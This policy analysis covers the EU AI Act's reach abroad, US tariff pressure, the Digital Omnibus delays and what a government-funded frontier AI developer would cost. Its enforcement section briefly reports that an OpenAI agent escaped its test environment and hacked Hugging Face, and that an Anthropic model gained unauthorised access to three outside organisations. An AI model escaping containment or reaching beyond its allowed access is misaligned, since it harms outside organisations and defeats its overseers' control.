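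Most of the delays did little damage. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build on it from the first day. The UK never waited for the top model. Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies held back no publicly released model from either market. Meta was the least willing to serve Europe on the same terms, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU. It is also the only one of the four that refused to sign the code.

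Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the gap between 7% and 11% can't come mainly from the text of the law. GovAI attributes it to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. This is encouraging for a government that wants to regulate without losing access, because clear guidance costs little to provide.

The delayed European releases give less support to the theory that duties on training spread most readily. Data protection law can affect how models are trained, yet in these cases the companies released the model in America before Europe. Some may later have changed the product everywhere, but a count of release dates would not show this.

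### Few governments have copied the Act

Many governments copied the GDPR, but a survey from about 2025 by Anda Bologa of CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, found little sign that they were doing the same with the AI Act. Peru had passed two AI laws that echo the Act, though analysts doubted that the country could enforce them. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar bills, but Canada's has lapsed, and industry pressure had already weakened parts of Brazil's. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it belongs to the EU's single market and takes on much of EU law anyway.

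Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland chose lighter approaches than the EU's, mostly guidance or small changes to existing law. South Korea's law uses the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but leaves out the EU's heavy checks before launch.

Bologa collects several explanations. The Act combines product safety audits with tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes, and even European lawyers find it hard to follow. It came before international bodies had settled on an approach. It also puts much of the cost on companies before they can sell anything, which puts off governments that expect AI to do more good than harm. Bologa thinks a serious accident might still change their minds.

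These objections mainly concern the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The part on frontier models is shorter and applies to only a handful of companies, so it should be easier to copy. American states have the laws most like it.

### California and New York

California passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, two months after the EU published its code. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has since passed a third law, Senate Bill 315. The table is based on METR's comparison.

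| | EU (Act and code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Public | Public, with more detail | Public, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Goes to the AI Office | Public | Public | Public |
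| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developer discloses any it used | Developer discloses any it used | Yearly audit of procedures, from 2028 |

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including these four, and found the same core duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish some version of it, assess the model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. Someone arguing for a Brussels effect could point out that the EU was the first to make these duties law.

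Lawyers who have compared the texts disagree. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* describes a "Return of the Brussels Effect" in California, but one of its examples is a separate law requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A corporate lawyer named Fine, writing for a privacy professionals' association, sees little in common between SB 53 and the AI Act except that both are governance frameworks. That is fair for the Act as a whole but much less so for the code's safety chapter.

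The order of events suggests that SB 53 and the EU's code have common origins. California's legislature had passed an earlier, stricter bill with the same core duties, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, ten months before the EU's code existed. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. According to CSIS, the people negotiating the EU's rules also used that order as a benchmark.

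Many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing the group that drafted the code's measures for reducing risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and the first-named author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned. The same few developers lobbied in both places, often alongside the same campaign groups. CSIS calls the result "coevolution" and doubts that the EU exported its model.

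CSIS has a reason to prefer that conclusion, because its report urges Washington to build on the state laws, and the current administration would be unlikely to welcome rules from Brussels. But the details of the laws support the conclusion. If California had worked from the European text, SB 53 would probably have kept some of its details. Instead, SB 53 uses the American threshold and defines catastrophe by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, while the EU counts harms to health, rights, infrastructure and the environment.

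New York's AI law copied parts of California's. An earlier draft covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths. The final version adopted California's revenue test and its threshold of 50 deaths. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also describes the New York law as closely following California's.

European rules played a small part in the Californian debate. While Newsom was considering new legislation, OpenAI wrote to him that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with the state's, according to the news report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. Siegmann and Anderljung had in mind nearly the reverse, that companies already following EU rules would lobby for the same rules at home, whereas OpenAI used its compliance in Europe as a reason to be spared another law.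 California did not accept the European half of the argument. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the state can treat federal standards for incident reporting as equivalent to its own, but the law has no such provision for the EU's.

Anthropic comes closer to the predicted pattern. It signed the code in Europe and supported SB 53 in California, although it was also promoting its own transparency proposal to American legislators. Preparing European paperwork may have made some developers less hostile to a similar law at home. That would be a weaker influence than the Brussels effect, and nobody has measured it.

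### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on experience representing GPAI providers and contrasts the requests with the very cooperative supervision of the year before.

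Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that week that the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

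Publicly known enforcement up to early December 2026 consists of requests like these, which are a separate step from opening proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission began similarly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission's early cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others produced no fines in the first year, but argues that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission was asking detailed questions. The AI Office still regards informal technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

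OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

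Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers accidents of this sort. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so an escape during testing might fall outside the law. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. That argument is stronger if the model was already on sale in some form than if it had never been released.

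A successful EU order on containment would be the clearest case yet of an EU rule changing conduct abroad, because developers test their agents mostly in the United States and a better-sealed test environment there protects organisations everywhere. If the lawyers are right, however, the EU has little say over a model until its developer brings it to market. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state a summary, normally every three months.

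## Can outside pressure make the EU weaken its rules?

Developers will take the AI Office's questions seriously only if the Commission would eventually fine an American company or take its model off the market. Doing so costs the EU little directly, but the US government can make it expensive by putting tariffs on European goods unrelated to AI. The main weakness of regulatory leverage is that a rule binds a foreign company only while the regulator is willing to bear the cost of keeping it. A company that expects the regulator to give in has less reason to comply.

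A US tariff increase could involve much more money than a fine under the AI Act. EU companies sell roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra tariff of five percentage points would come to about €25 billion a year if trade held steady. The largest fine Alphabet could face under the Act's rules for general-purpose models is a little over €9 billion. If the Commission believed that fining a developer raised the chance of such a tariff by ten percentage points, the expected cost would be €2.5 billion a year. Carmakers and steelmakers would bear much of it, and they gain little from rules on AI. But tariffs also cost American importers money, so the EU can reasonably discount some of the threats.

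### Tariffs, dependence and withheld products

In July 2025 the EU and the United States agreed, at Turnberry in Scotland, to cap American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. In August President Trump put every country with digital taxes or regulations "on notice", and Reuters reported that the White House was considering sanctions on officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (both cited by the news site PYMNTS). In September, after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion in an antitrust case, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 allows the president to tax imports from countries whose trade practices American officials find unreasonable or discriminatory.

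Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025) reports that by December 2025, American officials had made clear that tariffs on European steel and aluminium would stay until the EU eased some of its rules. The Office of the US Trade Representative also threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services. It named several European companies that do business in America, including Mistral, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. This complicates the case for using a national champion to increase Europe's bargaining power, because the US can also penalise a champion that has American customers.

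In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. The next day Trump published a post that he called formal notice of a trade investigation (Corlin and Ruffino, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026). He also said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union*, 2026).

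These threats are hard to assess. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes that a new investigation would take months, and that Trump has carried out some tariff threats and retreated from others. The steel demand has lasted longer. A Politico report that the campaigner Penfrat (2026) reposted in October says Washington has renewed it, this time asking for softer enforcement of the DMA in return.

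Almost all of this pressure concerned the DMA, the Digital Services Act and digital taxes. The members of Congress who asked for an investigation in July 2026 named the first two (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), from a Washington think tank that supports the investigation, objects that the DMA's thresholds overwhelmingly capture American firms. The AI Act has been a lesser target, but the same objection would apply to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, simply because American companies train most of the models above it.

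Europe's dependence on American technology and protection gives Washington other means of pressure. EU members use American cloud services and chips, and most rely on NATO for their defence. Cutting off cloud services would badly damage the American companies that sell them, so threatening to do so over a fine would not be very credible. A threat to withdraw military support is more credible, because that support costs the United States money. European governments that need American help for Ukraine have a reason to avoid a fight over digital rules, even if Washington never links the two. Washington can also punish individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

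Companies can threaten to withhold products, but they would lose revenue by doing so. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Apple has been more persistent. It has kept some iPhone features from Europeans, blaming the DMA, and in September 2025 it called for the law's repeal. GovAI found that developers of language models have held products back from Europe less often over time. A late feature annoys customers, but it harms Europe much less than a tariff on cars would.

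### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, with a separate bill for the AI Act. The bill's main purpose was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. Under the proposal, these rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, made those deadlines the fixed start dates.

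Parliament approved the bill in June 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The bill is now law as Regulation 2026/1744. The table compares the original timetable with the current one in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026.

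| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test scheme) per country | August 2026 | August 2027 |
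| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes made without consent and child abuse images | None | December 2026 |

ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the omnibus also simplified obligations for smaller organisations. The omnibus gave some companies, such as a hospital supplier in Bavaria, an extra year to comply. But it did not postpone the duties that matter most for influence over frontier developers, so the American laboratories got no comparable extension.

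The official reasons were that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the high-risk rules, and that member states were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise compliance. The standards bodies had missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025 and then a later one of August 2025. The Commission also said the changes would reduce burdens on business and make Europe more competitive.

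### American pressure or worry about growth?

On 4 July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year delay, a Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed one. The trade deal, Trump's threats of August and September, and the second missed deadline for standards all came in between. In September, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. A year earlier, his report on European competitiveness had blamed regulation for part of the continent's weak growth. The timing is therefore consistent with both US pressure and reasons within Europe, and what the Commission chose to change is better evidence of why it acted.

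The omnibus would have been an odd way to satisfy Washington. American officials were complaining about the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which the Commission went on enforcing. In December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, and opened antitrust investigations into how Alphabet and Meta use their own AI on their platforms. Greer said he was disappointed, according to Semafor's *US 'disappointed' with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). The omnibus mainly helped companies that put AI into machines, medical devices and office software, many of them European, and did not change the part of the AI Act that falls most heavily on American companies.

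The growth explanation also accounts for the speed. Without an amendment, the first high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August 2026, so legislators had to finish by then. That deadline makes it look less suspicious that Parliament approved the omnibus in the same week of June that it ratified the American trade deal. The trade deal passed by 440 votes to 151, and Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, describes that vote as leaving the future of the DMA and the Digital Services Act unresolved. Both bills had been pending for some time, and only the omnibus had a legal deadline that summer.

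American pressure may still have played a part. European officials responded to Greer's complaints by saying they had begun to delay or ease forthcoming rules, so they at least hoped for some diplomatic credit. Threats may also have discouraged the Commission from proposing stricter rules or opening cases, which the omnibus would not show. But judging by what changed, the missing standards and worry about growth explain most of the retreat. Most of the lobbying for the delay came from within Europe, so a government that blames Washington for it would probably draw the wrong lesson.

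Concessions have not done much to reduce US pressure either. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that the EU narrowed its laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains under pressure from businesses, and Washington replied that the cuts did not go far enough. Other US tariffs are unrelated to digital rules. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found fault with 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. It proposes a 15% tariff on EU goods in that case, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). If tariffs are likely to come anyway, the EU gains less by weakening a law to avoid them.

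### Workable rules or a reward for waiting

Supporters of the omnibus argue that it saves the AI Act from an unworkable timetable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. The delay in publishing standards supports the argument about the timetable. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, meaning one formally recognised by the EU, are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The first such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, two months after the original start date. Under the old timetable, companies would have had to guess what regulators wanted, and small companies would have paid consultants to help.

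Digital rights groups saw the proposal as a rollback of protections that legislators had only just agreed. They also had a point that delays reward companies for not preparing. Suppose two companies sell recruitment software, and one spends €1 million to be ready for August 2026 while the other waits. The delay lets the second company keep its money for another 16 months and then follow a finished standard instead of guessing, so next time both will wait. Fixed dates make this problem smaller than it would have been under the Commission's original plan, but most of the standards are still unfinished. If they are late again, the argument for the first delay will apply equally to a second.

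Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, is also dissatisfied with the delay but, unlike the rights groups, thinks the AI Act overregulates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time and that companies will eventually face the same excessive demands.

Frontier developers have less reason to wait, since their duties already apply and the AI Office is asking questions. But a developer facing a fine could borrow an argument from the high-risk debate and complain that it never had an official standard to follow. As of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It recommends the code of practice instead, which helps a developer show compliance but does not bring the legal presumption that comes with following an official standard. The Commission's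 best reply would be to point to the code, which most of the large American developers have signed.

### What the EU could do in return

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, was written for cases in which another country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular measure. The main example at the time was China's treatment of Lithuania, whose exports were blocked after it let Taiwan open an office under Taiwan's own name.

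The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case of suspected coercion. The Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether there is coercion. This decision needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission then tries to negotiate an end to the coercion. If that fails, the EU can respond with tariffs or with limits on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property rights. The options beyond tariffs matter in a dispute with the United States, which sells Europe more services than it buys from Europe. The EU could, for example, shut an American cloud company out of European public contracts.

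The US demand over steel seems close to the legal definition of economic coercion, since it links a tariff to the enforcement of a particular European law. The United States can reply that it imposed the steel tariffs for national security reasons and is only declining to lower them. The larger obstacles are political. Governments with big exports to America fear another round of tariffs, and those near Russia fear losing American protection. Restricting cloud or AI services would also hurt the European companies and ministries that use them, because they have few good substitutes. The EU has not yet used its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

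The EU has responded to American pressure by delaying a trade deal. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. French president Emmanuel Macron urged the EU to consider the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The European Parliament took the milder step of freezing its work on the trade deal, which would remove EU tariffs on most American industrial goods. Trump dropped the threat within days. The freeze was still in place in March, when Kroet reported that lawmakers wanted more clarity about American tariffs after a US Supreme Court ruling had disrupted the earlier ones. Nobody can say how much the freeze contributed to Trump's retreat, since financial markets also fell and NATO was negotiating with him. But Parliament was able to impose it quickly and with only a majority vote.

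The Commission has mostly responded to US pressure with talks. *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, agreed to a "digital dialogue" with Washington but insisted that the EU could not wipe out its rules. The steel tariffs remained. In March, Brussels had promised to respond "firmly and proportionally" to any breach of the deal, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Trade Probe Allegations of Market Overcapacity* (2026). When the White House announced new tariffs in July over forced labour, Brussels did not retaliate, on the grounds that they respected the 15% cap. The EU has thus treated the cap as its limit, and Washington can apply a good deal of pressure without exceeding it.

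European leaders have become more willing to risk a dispute with the US. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) sees the Greenland affair as the turning point, though it had nothing to do with technology. In late November 2026, leaders were open to a fight over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Trump had already threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning such taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). Leaders' willingness to argue about a tax is encouraging for the AI Act, but a fine against a frontier developer under the Act would be a better test, and the Commission has not yet imposed one.

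### A smaller market acting alone

Canada, which has fewer defences against US pressure than the EU, has already backed down on a similar measure. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later the Canadian government cancelled it, just before the first payments were due. The United States buys about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, compared with about a fifth of the goods the EU sells outside the bloc. The tax would have raised substantial revenue for Canada. A testing requirement whose benefits are uncertain and go mostly to people in other countries would presumably be even harder to defend.

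Washington has warned other countries not to follow the EU. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against the EU and said it would take a similar approach to countries that pursue "an EU-style strategy", according to MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025). The United States had already opened a Section 301 investigation into Brazil's digital and payment policies in July 2025. Daily Torch (2026), an American opinion site, praises the investigation as a defence against foreign red tape.

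If a country copies rules that developers already follow, they are unlikely to leave, but the American government may still object to the law and put tariffs on the country's exports. A country such as Britain, whose own AI bill has been slow to arrive, could lower the risk of tariffs by copying California's rules instead of the EU's. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, which American developers must already do at home, so USTR would find it harder to call the law discriminatory. However, the country could not ask for much more than California does.

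## What does it take to build a frontier developer and keep it at the frontier?

A smaller country that can't demand much more of developers than California already does may prefer to fund a frontier developer of its own. Estimates of the cost range from a few hundred million dollars to half a trillion, mostly because the low ones cover a single training run and the high ones cover a company that keeps up with OpenAI and Anthropic for several years.

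### What the money pays for

The price of a training run is the easiest part to work out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides the number of operations in the run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly rent per chip. The chip it uses can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The paper assumes that the main training run achieves 15% to 35% of that and that the rent is $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those figures, a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, costs about $120 million to $560 million. A mid-range case, with 100,000 chips running for 39 days, costs about $190 million.

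Many of the best models need less computation than that. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated this number. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, which raises the cost per operation.

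A government that knew exactly what to run could probably train a model close to the frontier for a few hundred million dollars. Finding out what to run costs much more. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. (The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without it.) The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. At these ratios, a $190 million final run implies total R&D compute spending of between $0.8 billion and $2 billion.

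Developers also have to pay staff and run the model for customers. Epoch AI has broken down Anthropic's costs for 2025, using press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year.

| Anthropic's spending in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4.1 |
| Compute for serving customers | about 2.7 |
| Staff, data and everything else | about 2.9 |
| Total | 9.7 |

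Compute took 57% to 70% of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced in *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). The estimates do not list data separately. Some of its cost is counted under compute, because developers use models to generate training material, and some goes to licences and to specialists who write or grade examples.

Energy is a small part of the cost, but securing it can cause long delays. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, modelled the finances of data centres and found that getting power quickly matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. It estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime.

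### Why the bill comes back

A frontier model doesn't stay at the frontier for long, so its developer has to start paying for the next one before revenue from the last one has covered its cost. Each generation has also needed more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. In 2025, about half of this computing power was used for research and training, and half for serving users. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

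Anthropic's costs have risen even faster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the three months to September, up from $10.6 billion the quarter before and nearly twice what the company spent in all of 2025. Revenue was $17 billion. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts.

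Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, to get cheaper capacity. That total overstates what a newcomer would need to spend to enter, because it covers many years and much of the capacity will serve paying customers. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the part due within twelve months at $70 billion. Still, a newcomer has to compete for chips and building crews with a company that can sign contracts of this size.

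Customers and investors fund the leading developers. A latecomer would have to pay for years of research before it had anything to sell, and would then have to compete with better-known products. Even large amounts of money and compute don't guarantee a place at the frontier. xAI had the equivalent of about 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic.

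This rate of growth can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that worldwide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of existing compute. Once they can no longer increase their share, perhaps within a few years, quadrupling their compute each year would require total spending to more than double annually. A slowdown would help a latecomer, but the leaders would keep the chips they already had.

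### Leicht's estimate of $500 billion

The most detailed public costing of a middle-power frontier developer is Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026). In his proposal, a coalition starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, with places open for Britain, Japan and South Korea, would set up one company, run like an American AI lab and funded mostly by governments. The items below total $486 billion to $511 billion over four years.

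| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million recent Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies and money for host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned compute until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
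| Use of foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips and claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude. He assumes the company would need less compute to serve customers than an American rival, because it would have few customers at first, but would pay more to build because it lacks experience. He expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and, if all goes well, a frontier model within about two years of launch.

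Leicht's estimate for staff looks high in places. He allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at his own rate of $5–8 million a year each, they would cost $3–5 billion over four years. He allows another $40 billion for 3,000 staff, which is more than $3 million per person per year. He argues that the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares, and he adds $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they give up by leaving. But even if he has overestimated the whole staff bill by half, correcting it would reduce the project's total cost by only a few per cent.

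The number of chips matters far more. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits in 2027. If half of 12 gigawatts goes to research, Leicht's coalition would finish its four-year build with about as much research capacity as OpenAI plans to have in 2027. Doubling the chips to keep up with later growth would raise his total cost to between $760 billion and $810 billion, not counting any extra energy. If half the chips were enough, the total would be around $350 billion.

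The price also depends on how soon governments act. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said he expected it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months they wait. At that rate, two years of negotiation among the members would raise it to $900 billion. Applying the Carnegie Endowment's estimate to 5–6 gigawatts gives a much smaller cost, about $25–30 billion for a year's delay, but that covers only the data centres' losses, while Leicht's figure includes the cost of catching up with competitors who have advanced in the meantime.

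Spread over four years, $500 billion is about 0.5% of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, so they could afford it. Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree to spend it, because the project has no clear business case and needs American chips. It would also need American coding agents at the start, since these do much of the work in a modern laboratory, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for building rivals. If Washington refuses to allow the sales, they can't buy the chips or the agents at any price.

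### Do falling costs let latecomers in?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a country that only wants to match last year's best model can wait for the cost to fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that took $190 million of computation to train last year would take about $32 million this year and $5 million next year.

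The leader benefits from the same improvements. With $190 million it can now train a model that would have cost over $1.1 billion a year ago. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both become six times more efficient. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's *effective compute*, meaning operations multiplied by how much developers get out of each one. If effective compute is a fair stand-in for capability, the follower's delay is

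*years behind = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in the leader's effective compute).*

The table applies this to a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute. The fourfold growth is OpenAI's recent rate for its total computing power, but individual training runs may be growing more slowly.

| What happens each year | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Both gain sixfold in efficiency, and neither adds compute | About 15 months |
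| Both gain sixfold, and both quadruple their compute | About 9 months |
| The same, but the follower also gets a lasting threefold saving by copying the leader | 4 to 5 months |
| Both gain sixfold, but only the leader quadruples its compute | 9 months at first, and 5 months more every year |

Faster progress reduces the number of months by which a follower trails the leader, but not the gap in capability. Being nine months behind a fast-moving leader can mean as large a gap as being 15 months behind a slower one. The follower keeps its place only if its compute grows as fast as the leader's, so its budget doesn't fall even as each unit of capability gets cheaper.

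Leaders may also be gaining more than followers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published on how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. They found that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent monitoring group had found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Neither finding includes a comparison with followers. But if leaders speed up their research with models that outsiders can't use, followers will not share all of the gain.

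Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which latecomers can copy more easily than data centres. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use most of the research compute.

### How Chinese developers have stayed close

Chinese companies provide the best evidence that a follower can stay within months of the lead. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used, though the OpenAI figure is close to a guess. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are still Chinese and some months behind the best American models.

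Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up. It might invent better methods, but richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. It might copy the leader's methods, as academics did when they came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But richer laboratories can also copy methods from poorer ones, particularly when the poorer ones publish, and using a copied method still requires a new training run that may take months.

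Training on a leading model's answers, often called *distillation*, helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. This is roughly the saving in the third row of the table above. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. Followers depend on leaders for this shortcut, because leaders can keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.

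A laboratory funded by European or Canadian taxpayers would find distillation harder. It could try to buy permission, but leading developers have little reason to sell it to a rival. Distilling without permission would break the developer's terms of use, give the US government an obvious reason to retaliate, and probably force the laboratory to explain itself to a national audit office.

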